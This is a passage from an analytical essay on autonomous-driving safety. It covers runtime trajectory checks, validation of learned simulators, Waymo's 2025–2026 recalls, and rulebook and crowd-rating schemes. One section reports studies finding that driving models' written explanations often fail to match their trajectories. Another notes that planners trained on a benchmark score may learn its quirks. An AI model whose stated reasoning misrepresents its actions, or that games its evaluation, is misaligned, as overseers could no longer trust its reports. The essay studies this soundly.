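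On the predicted maps, the clearance from the edge of the road was off by half a metre on average, more than the 0.4-metre threshold for an alarm. The check corrected serious failures in 53 scenes and caused new ones in 9. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the maps, which come from the same camera images as the trajectories.

They also trained the driver on the check's results, this time giving the check correct maps. The driver's score rose by 0.92 points, three times the gain from using the check on board. After this training, the onboard check brought no measurable improvement, though it still helped slightly when given correct maps. The driver had apparently learned to avoid most of the errors the check could catch, and the remaining errors came largely from perception. Waymo may face a similar problem, because it uses its explicit objects and road features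 for both onboard checks and training feedback.

### Simulators that are themselves learned

Waymo tests its driver over tens of billions of simulated miles, in scenes generated by another version of its foundation model. A conventional simulator follows equations that engineers can compare with measurements, whereas a learned one predicts what happens next based on recordings. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that those recordings mostly show ordinary human driving. If the software under test does something people rarely do, the simulator has little basis for predicting the result.

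They propose five levels of evidence for such a simulator:

- Level 0: its video looks realistic.
- Level 1: different actions by the car produce suitably different results.
- Level 2: its developers state the conditions and the length of time for which its predictions hold, and it refuses to simulate anything else.
- Level 3: testers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure.
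- Level 4: within the stated conditions, success in simulation predicts success on the road.

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two openly available models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They commanded manoeuvres in 400 recorded scenes and used another network to identify what the simulated car did. Vista's video was more realistic on two standard measures, but its simulated car carried out the commanded manoeuvre only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for random guessing. The average error in position stayed within 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane, for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona. If passing the stopped delivery van takes 4 seconds, neither model could reliably simulate the end of the manoeuvre.

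Zeng and Dong (2026) similarly conclude in their survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, that better-looking predictions do not necessarily lead to safer driving.

Waymo's simulator is probably much better than these two. It builds its scenes from explicit objects and roads, which makes it easier to keep them physically correct. Waymo also has more than 200 million driverless miles to compare the simulator with, so few companies are better placed to supply the level 4 evidence. For instance, Waymo could publish the simulator's predictions of how often its cars would brake hard or crash in a new city, and then publish the actual figures.

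### Whether a driver's stated reasons match its driving

Some driving models write a short explanation before they produce a trajectory, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." If the explanation were reliable, a program could check the trajectory against it, even if the network produces no list of objects.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a driving model's written reasoning affects its driving. They took four models, including two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo, and changed the meaning of the text while leaving the camera images alone. For example, text saying that the car would stop for a pedestrian might be changed to say that the path was clear. They then subtracted the effect of rewording that kept the meaning. The largest remaining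 shift in trajectory from any change of meaning was 19% of the shift from blanking out the cameras. For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with dots generally had a larger effect than changing its meaning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes the reasoning in the driving models it tested as "functionally decorative".

Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction in the unedited text with where the car went. AutoVLA's trajectory matched in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, no better than a coin toss. The figure for Alpamayo 1.5 may be too low, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by whether the trajectory ended to the left or right of where it began. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) give an example in which the same model's text announces a nudge to the left. The trajectory ends 6.6 metres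 to the right because the road bends that way, but the car does move left within its lane. Yu and colleagues also cite a simulator study, VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does influence its actions.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum examined 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations by hand. A third were unreliable, usually because they referred to something that wasn't there or wasn't clearly visible. Of the 100 reliable ones, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't match the explanation. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, although nine unsafe trajectories are a small sample.

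They then built programs to find mismatches automatically. The best one gave a large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the text, the trajectory and the car's position relative to its lane. It found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. As a safety check, it flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simpler program, which raised an alarm whenever another road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds, flagged four of the unsafe trajectories and 33 of the safe ones. These results cover only the explanations that people had already selected as reliable. A car would have to make that selection itself, and Alpamayo produces a new plan ten times a second.

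Training can make the text and the action agree more often. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had their model fill in a fixed form with the important objects, the available lanes and its intention. A rule-based program then penalised contradictions, such as accelerating with a pedestrian in the car's path. In complex scenes, the share of answers that passed every rule rose from 62% to 97%. The model chose the correct action in 80% of all test scenes, up from 71%.

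On rare and difficult scenes, such as heavy rain or unusual signs, 85% of the answers were consistent but only 65% of the actions were correct. The program compares the action with the model's own description of the scene, so if the model leaves a pedestrian out of that description, a decision to accelerate can pass the check. The model chose only general actions such as "decelerate" or "left", and Yang and colleagues have not yet tested it in control of a car.

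## Waymo's failures at school buses, floods and closed roads

In 2025 and 2026 Waymo's driverless cars passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater and entered freeway lanes that were closed for construction. In some cases the car had the information it needed but responded badly, in others it failed to recognise what was in front of it, and in one a human gave it the wrong answer.

American law requires a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles to file a recall with NHTSA. Waymo owns all its cars and fixes most defects with a software update, often before filing the recall.

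| Filed | Problem | Cars | Fix at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Collisions with chains and gates | 1,212 | Finished in December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Finished in November |
| May 2026 | Entering floodwater | 3,791 | Temporary limits on where and when cars drive |
| July 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Finished in June |
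| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Unfinished |
| November 2026 | Mishandling police hand signals | 4,488 | Finished earlier that month |

The totals rise mostly because the fleet grew. Press counts for November differ. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 cars for each recall, apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, mentions a report of 3,871 cars. The reporter probably took that figure from the July filing, which gives the same total.

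The earliest of these recalls followed 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes them to how its system detected the barrier or how it responded to it. Some of the later failures were also in detection and others in deciding what to do, and the filings describe them in more detail.

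### A new prediction method and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has swung out its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In mid-September 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. This change sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then drove past the bus to get out of the way.

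A small change in a prediction can have this effect if an action depends on a threshold. As an invented example, suppose the car moves whenever it estimates a more than 50% chance that it is blocking a bus. If the old method gave 40% for a scene and the new one gives 60%, a car that used to wait now drives off. The new method could still be better on average, and a test of its predictions alone might not reveal the problem.

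In Atlanta on 22 September, a Waymo came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down its left side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

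By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 school bus incidents involving Waymo's cars and had asked the company to stop driving when buses pick up and drop off children. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall 11 days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

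Waymo's engineers had found the cause in October, and the company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. After the update, the cars prioritised staying stopped for a bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way. This is a better fix than adjusting the prediction, because the car can be wrong about blocking the bus and still wait. But the new priority applies only if the car recognises that the signals are active.

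Waymo said that no collisions had occurred and that it knew of 12 citations linked to the fault. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo says the update made its cars better than human drivers at avoiding this, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. That may be true, but the recall filing contains no rates to check it against. A fair comparison would count illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same streets. Austin's school officials counted at least five further illegal passes by Waymo's cars after the update.

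### The wrong answer in Austin

One of the later incidents had a different cause. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

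The car's response to its own doubt was reasonable up to that point, because it stopped and asked. What it should have done with the answer depends on how sure it was beforehand, which the NTSB has not published. Suppose its sensors had made it 90% sure that the signals were active, and that remote workers get such questions wrong 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of active signals after a "no" is

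0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98)

or about 16%. That is far too high for driving past a bus that is loading children. If a second worker independently gave the same answer, the probability would fall to about 0.4%, although two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake. Waymo has said that its cars treat a remote answer as one input among others. If so, either the car had little evidence of its own that the signals were active, or it gave the answer too much weight.

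The car also had little reason to hurry. It had no passenger, and a longer wait would mainly have delayed the vehicle behind it.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did, which supports Waymo's point that people break this law too. But a child or a bus driver who has seen a car stop will expect it to stay stopped. So setting off again may be more dangerous than driving straight past, because the child may already have started to cross.

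On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the previous year's update had worked. It covers 2,895 cars, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That alone doesn't show that the update failed, because most incidents could have come later even if the weekly rate had fallen a long way. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the query began about 50 weeks after the update was complete. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period, an unchanged weekly rate would have produced about 110 in the second, ignoring school holidays.

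The later incidents show that the update did not solve the whole problem. To judge how much it achieved, NHTSA would have to separate cases in which the car still moved to get out of the way from those in which it failed to recognise the signals or received bad advice.

### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the defect is that its cars tend to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads, which could lead to loss of control.

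Slowing down is a good response to many kinds of doubt, such as whether a child might run out from behind a van. It also helps in shallow water, where a fast car can lose its grip. But if the water is too deep, entering it slowly is still dangerous.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the water is too deep. Losing the car costs 100, stopping and turning back costs 5, and slowing down costs 1. The expected costs of the car's options are then:

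- Drive on at normal speed: 0.4 × 100 = 40
- Slow down and drive in anyway: 1 + 40 = 41
- Stop and turn back: 5
- Slow down, look, and turn back only if the water is too deep: 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3

Slowing down is the best first move if the car then makes a decision, but otherwise it is the worst. The last option assumes that a closer look settles the question. That may be optimistic, because a car's sensors mostly measure the water's surface, not its depth. If the car is still unsure at the water's edge, it should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 5%, because at 5% the expected loss from driving on (5% of 100) equals the loss from turning back.

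Slowing down also gives the car more time to decide. With gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 13 metres from 20 mph, so a slower car can get closer to the water before it has to decide whether to stop. A planner with these options needs a rule that the car must start braking by the last point from which it can still stop before the water, unless the planner has by then concluded that the water is passable. The fail-safe trajectories in the Munich method work this way.

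The filing covers only "higher speed roadways", and Waymo doesn't say why. One possible reason is that the designers made the cars less likely to stop on these roads, because stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind.

As an interim measure, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes on the day of the incident to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This protects even a car that would fail to recognise the water, but it also keeps cars off roads that may turn out to be dry. NHTSA reminded Waymo that it still had to file a description of the final remedy.

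### Thirteen cars in freeway construction zones

The first freeway recall concerned 13 incidents in which cars entered construction zones. One car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they wrongly prioritised avoiding "other freeway hazards". Waymo says the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure. For the Bay Area, it joins the two causes with "and/or" and does not say which applied to which cars or what the hazards were.

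Suppose the planner's priorities are wrong, and it adds a penalty of 10 for staying close to a lorry that is drifting out of its lane but only 5 for crossing a line of cones. The car will then steer between the cones even if it recognises them. Better cameras would not change that decision. Raising the penalty for crossing cones above 10 would, but only in cars that recognise the cones.

Elliot Slade, a passenger, posted a video that week of a Bay Area ride. Slade wrote that the car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" and that police chased it. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that Waymo named no particular incident when it paused freeway service, saying only that it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings" into its software.

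The failures cluster because the cars share their software. If one Waymo misreads a closure, the next may well make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones. But after the first car entered a closed lane, Waymo could have sent the location to every other car in the area.

The June update addressed both causes by improving recognition and ranking construction zones above other freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Slowing is more useful here than at the flood, because a car that is already among workers does less harm at a lower speed, although it still has to find a way out. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures beforehand and made remote assistance staff better able to help a car that had entered one. The company began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

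### More closed lanes and a freeway ban

The cars entered closed lanes again in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked as closed with cones.

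By then Waymo had tried three remedies: restrictions in April, software installed in June and an update in November. Its cars entered closed roads again after each one. It is impossible to tell whether the cars were improving without knowing how many closures they handled correctly. But three entries within days of an update suggest that the update did not fix the main cause.

The day after those entries, a Waymo tried to get past a police "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The first time Hogan encountered a traffic break, Hogan didn't know what it was but slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway.

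If the software detected only a slow vehicle that kept changing lanes, passing it on the clear side would have seemed sensible. Passing might also have satisfied a minimum-distance rule like the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. But the car failed to infer what the officer wanted, which other drivers would have expected it to do without a sign.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways that week. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the United States on 18 November and filed both of that month's recalls the next day. A final fix for closed lanes was still in development.

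Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and described the recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety. The lack of collisions is weak evidence about the risk, because even if one such entry in five led to a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of no collisions in 11 entries. The outcome also depends on where the workers are standing. Hogan expects that the cars' ability to avoid obstacles would have kept the roadblock incident from ending badly. That seems plausible for vehicles and people in plain view, but less so for a worker who steps out from behind a lorry because the lane is supposed to be empty.

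### When a police officer disappears from view

The other November recall did follow a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions at a junction before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

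The public descriptions are brief, but they suggest that the car stopped obeying the order when it lost sight of the person who gave it, even though the order still applied. Chen and colleagues' simulated car made a similar mistake when the probability it assigned to a hidden pedestrian fell while the view was still blocked.

The car could handle this by estimating the probability that the order still stands. Suppose an officer holds traffic for 30 seconds on average and is equally likely to release it at any moment. Two seconds after the officer disappears from view, the probability that the order still stands is e^(−2/30), or about 94%, so the car should wait even if the traffic light is green. After two minutes the probability is about 2%, and the car has good reason to move up slowly for a better view or ask for help.

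### Too many questions at once

Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, stopping in the street while they waited for delayed answers from remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and ask a human only occasionally. Police were directing traffic at some junctions, and the city had advised residents to stay at home, according to Waymo's post as reprinted by CleanTechnica.

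Any remote assistance team sized for ordinary days relies on cars needing help at different times, and can fall behind when too many need it at once. Suppose, for illustration, that ten workers can each answer three requests a minute, or 30 in total. On an ordinary day the cars send 10 requests a minute and get quick answers. If a power cut raises that to 40, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait five minutes.

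According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard to organise if the system handles each car's request separately.

Asking a human is worthwhile only if the answer is likely enough to improve the decision to justify the wait. Let e be the chance that the car would make a dangerous mistake on its own, h the chance that it would make one after asking, and L the cost of that mistake, expressed in seconds of delay. The car should ask if it expects to wait less than

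(e − h) × L

Suppose that at a dark signal e is 1%, h is 0.1% and L, the harm from a mistake, is equivalent to an hour's delay, or 3,600 seconds. Asking is then worth a wait of up to 32 seconds, so the car should ask if an answer takes ten seconds but not if it takes five minutes. At a school bus, where a mistake could kill a child, L might be a thousand times greater. That would raise the limit to nine hours, so the car should wait however long the queue is. If the human is no more reliable than the car, as may have been true in Austin that morning, asking doesn't make a mistake less likely, even if the answer is instant.

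This suggests that a car should ask fewer questions about minor risks as the queue grows, leaving capacity for serious ones. A car that blocks a street also delays everyone behind it, which lowers the limit further at an ordinary junction.

During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It has since given the cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with dark signals "more decisively". This should reduce the need to ask a human for confirmation. A single dark signal might mean that the car's cameras have missed a lit lamp, but that is much less likely when the whole district has lost power. A more decisive car may also make more mistakes with nobody to correct them, and Waymo has published no figures on how often a human's answer changed what a car did.

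### Which failures a runtime check could have caught

A runtime check accepts or rejects the planned trajectory, so it can stop a bad decision only if its inputs include the facts that make the decision bad.

| Failure | What went wrong | Could a check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | Wrong belief or wrong response | Only if it detected the barrier |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Wrong belief about blocking the bus, and wrong priority | Yes, if it recognised the signals |
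| School bus, January 2026 | Wrong human advice | Only if it could overrule the human |
| Flood | Wrong response to doubt | Yes |
| Freeway construction | Wrong belief, wrong priority or both | Only if it recognised the closure |
| Hidden police officer | Probably a wrong belief that the order had ended | Only if it remembered the order |
| Power cut | Wrong response to doubt | No |

The flood is the clearest case for a check, because the car had already detected that the water might be impassable, and a program could have rejected any trajectory that entered it. Engineers could also set a hard limit against passing a school bus with its stop arm out, as happened that autumn. There is almost never a good reason to do that, whereas crossing a double yellow line is sometimes sensible. If Waymo's own checking layer was already running that autumn, it either had no such rule or allowed the car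 to move for the same reason the planner did.

Overruling a human is harder to justify, because the car requests human help only when its own perception is too uncertain. A check could still require stronger evidence for moving than for staying stopped. It might hold the car at a possible school bus until the cameras clearly showed the arms folding in, or until two people agreed that there were no arms.

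The construction zones in Phoenix were planned in advance, so a program that checked each route against the road authority's schedule could have rejected the ramp even if the cameras had missed every sign. An out-of-date schedule would also cause errors, but the schedule and the cameras would be unlikely to be wrong about the same closure.

Any test of trajectories would have approved every car that blocked a street during the power cut, because a stationary car keeps its distance from everything ahead, enters no forbidden lane and hits nobody. Preventing such blockages requires a limit on how long a car may stand in a traffic lane, and a safe place for it to go when the time runs out.

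## Rulebooks and ratings that record which driving people prefer

People don't want a self-driving car to keep blocking a traffic lane, even if the car is safe there. To act on such wishes, software needs a record of what people want from a car and which wishes come first when they conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), from the early driverless-car developer nuTonomy, proposed a format for this record.

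Each rule in a rulebook is a function that takes a complete outcome x, meaning the movements of the car and everyone around it, and gives a number r(x) for how badly that outcome violates the rule. Zero means full compliance. A speed-limit rule could count the seconds spent above the limit. A collision rule could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking lowers the score even when the car can no longer avoid hitting someone. A rulebook doesn't forbid any outcome outright, because the car must still choose an option when all of them are bad.

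A partial order ranks some rules above others and may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less than y does.

### Three ways past a double-parked car

In an invented example, a car that should keep 1 metre away from parked vehicles comes up behind a double-parked one, with nobody else near. It can wait, squeeze past inside its lane with 0.4 metres of clearance, or pull out 0.6 metres further, which gives the full metre but takes it 0.6 metres over the line. The "make progress" rule scores 1 if the car stays stuck and 0 if it gets past.

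| Rule, highest first | Wait | Squeeze past | Pull out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make progress | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep clearance (metres short) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stay in lane (metres over) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

In this order, pulling out is best and waiting is worst. If clearance and lane-keeping swap places, squeezing past becomes best, pulling out comes second and waiting is still last. The size of the violations makes no difference, so the car would pass within a few centimetres of the parked car's door to avoid putting a tyre over the line. If "make progress" moves to the bottom instead, waiting becomes best, and the car stays behind the parked car until its driver returns.

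The designer can also leave clearance and lane-keeping unranked against each other, with both still below progress. Passing either way is then preferred to waiting, but the rulebook doesn't rank the two ways of passing, so the planner may choose either. Censi and colleagues intend this freedom because they want public debate and regulation to fix the rankings that concern safety and liability, and manufacturers to fill in the rest. They proved that ranking two unranked rules never reverses a preference already in the rulebook. Adding a new rule carries the same guarantee only if it ranks below all the others.

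Even the order of the highest-ranked rules can be contentious. Censi and colleagues gave nuTonomy's planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close to avoid. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake before the impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way at a higher speed, though the people in those vehicles might well have preferred the gentler crash.

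NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs to rank, so they suggested sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups. Cars in service do sometimes get priorities wrong, as some of Waymo's school bus incidents showed.

### Asking drivers which video looks more reasonable

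A rulebook written by engineers may not match what other people want. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested one such rulebook at Motional, another developer of driverless cars. They built 92 simulated traffic scenes and 576 ways of driving through them. Sixty-five people, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched pairs of videos and picked the more reasonable drive. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

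Helou and colleagues measured agreement on each pair as

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who preferred each drive. A split of ten to four gives 0.43. On 45% of the pairs the figure was above 0.8, which means that more than nine people in ten agreed. On 11% it was 0.2 or less, a split no wider than 60 to 40.

Motional's specialists had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these answers. The competing models received the same 14 violation scores but learned from the answers how to weigh them. Helou and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to decide which drive in a pair the crowd preferred. It gives each drive a strength s such that drive 1 beats drive 2 with probability s₁ / (s₁ + s₂). The table shows how often each model picked the preferred drive.

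| Model | All pairs | Pairs with least agreement | Pairs with most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook, with a small decision tree for unranked pairs | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

The typical participant agreed with the crowd's preference 84.1% of the time, so no model had much room to do better. The rulebook did about as well as the other easily interpretable models, even though it was not trained on the answers.

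One pair of drives shows a more important difference than the averages do. One drive hit a pedestrian and the other hit a vehicle. Twenty-nine of 34 people preferred the drive that hit the vehicle, but the random forest and the logistic regression both picked the one that hit the pedestrian. The rulebook could not make that mistake, because its first rule protects pedestrians. The other five people may not have realized that the drive they preferred hit a pedestrian, since the videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened.

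In another pair, one drive passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and the other went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 people preferred the second, but the rulebook ranked the first higher because it put driving on the correct side above clearance. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. In the double-parking example, ignoring the first 0.7 metres over the line would make pulling out the best choice even with lane-keeping ranked above clearance.

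The test was also easy. The weather was always sunny, there were no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users did not react to the car.

### Scoring planners against rated trajectories

Waymo has since collected ratings on real and much harder scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recorded 20-second segments, chosen from situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as a flock of birds in the road or a rider falling off a scooter. For each rated scene, a model generates up to 64 possible trajectories, and trained raters choose three different ones, at least one of them good. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together.

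A planner under test receives camera images, the car's recent movement and a general direction, and proposes a path for the next five seconds. If its position is close enough to a rated trajectory, it earns that trajectory's rating s. Otherwise, the score shrinks with distance:

s × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the error divided by the permitted error, lengthwise or sideways, whichever ratio is larger. The planner's score is the best result from the three trajectories, averaged over its positions at 3 and 5 seconds, with a minimum of 4. At 11 m/s or more, the permitted error at 3 seconds is 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways. A plan that is 5 metres behind a trajectory rated 10 at 3 seconds therefore scores 10 × 0.1^0.25, or 5.6. If it is within the limits at 5 seconds, it scores 10 there, and its average is 7.8.

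These tolerances are too loose to judge close encounters. At 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo that struck a girl in Santa Monica, the limits at 3 seconds are about 3.3 metres lengthwise and 0.8 metres sideways. A plan could hit a child by running 3 metres past where the best trajectory stops, without lowering its score. In the double-parking example, squeezing past and pulling out are only 0.6 metres apart, so both could earn the better one's rating.

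The score is still more useful than the older measure, the average distance from the recorded path. The paper's supplement, *WOD-E2E* (2026), reports a test in a simulator where other road users could react. The trajectory that raters liked most also did best on the simulator's measures, such as collisions and progress, in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the trajectory closest to the recording.

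Scores have risen slowly. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) came first in the 2025 challenge with 7.99. The highest published score is now 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). It adds a controller to Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 that adjusts how strongly the model's written reasoning influences each step of building the trajectory. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 8.110 with a much smaller network that looks again at the parts of the image along each candidate path before ranking it. It scored 8.77 in construction zones but only 7.85 around cyclists.

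Rowe and colleagues found that the recorded driving scores just 8.13 on a separate set of scenes. Those scenes are probably easier than the hidden test, because an earlier version of their own planner scored 8.12 on them and 7.91 on the test. The best planners may therefore already beat the recorded driving on this measure. But some planners were also trained using the score, so part of their improvement may come from learning the quirks of the formula. Rowe and colleagues used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, and Sun and colleagues trained their network to predict it. According to Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, teams can also submit to the hidden test six times every 30 days, which leaves room for lucky results.

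### Hindsight, local habits and popular faults

Waymo's raters see the map, the camera images and everyone's tracks, including where people went after the car had to decide. The car didn't have that later information, so the ratings can penalise caution that was sensible at the time.

A car can pass a parked van at full speed or slowly. If nobody steps out, a rater might give the fast pass 10 and the slow one 9, for needless braking. If somebody does, the fast pass might get 0 and the slow one 10. With these scores and a pedestrian in one scene out of 1,000, the fast pass averages 9.99 and the slow one 9.00. Slowing down scores better only if a pedestrian appears in more than one scene in 11. The minimum score of 4 for planners raises that threshold to one in seven, because the fast pass then gets 4 instead of 0 when somebody steps out. Waymo's dataset partly avoids the problem by selecting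 scenes in which something happened, but a planner trained on ratings of ordinary streets would learn to pass vans at full speed. Raters could instead judge each trajectory using only what the car's sensors had detected when the trajectory began.

Preferences also depend on where people drive. Censi and colleagues propose a base rulebook with local additions. They would let cars use local data to learn details such as clearance, while the safety rules stay fixed at the top. Waymo's ratings can't yet show how much location matters, because the company has anonymised the cities. One of Rowe and colleagues' planners scored 7.74 on the American scenes when trained only on recordings from Japan, and 8.12 when trained on recordings from both countries. Since people in Japan drive on the left, this suggests that the score mostly measures skills that apply in both countries rather than local etiquette.

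A majority may also prefer driving that breaks the law, as all 14 people did in the wrong-side example. They were probably right about that case, but most viewers' approval isn't enough reason for a fleet to cross the centre line. A short video shows one crossing that went well, while a fleet repeats the manoeuvre thousands of times. Waymo's rubric deducts only 2 points for illegal driving, so an illegal trajectory with no other fault gets 8, the same as a legal one that brakes needlessly and wastes time. It also deducts no more than 2 points for a single safety fault, whereas under a rulebook with safety at the top, no improvement on a lower-ranked rule could make up for that fault.

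Planners that imitate recorded driving copy people's faults along with their skills, and because some of Waymo's recordings show its own software driving, planners trained on them copy the software too. Reinforcement learning can avoid this copying. *DriveZero* (2026) reports a planner trained this way that scored 95.8 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates plans by formula, against 94.8 for the recorded human driver. The planner was given the correct positions of everything around it, and it scored higher mainly because it made more progress. The human driver may have held back for a reason that the formula leaves out. *DriveReward* (2026), however, argues that preferences alone are not enough to judge a trajectory when driving has explicit measures of its own. It seems sensible to use both, the formula to guard against collisions and the ratings to judge manners.

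### Driving that other people can predict

A rater can give the highest score to a manoeuvre that the driver behind did not expect, so predictability is a separate requirement from a high rating. It depends on what other people believe about the car as well as on how the car moves.

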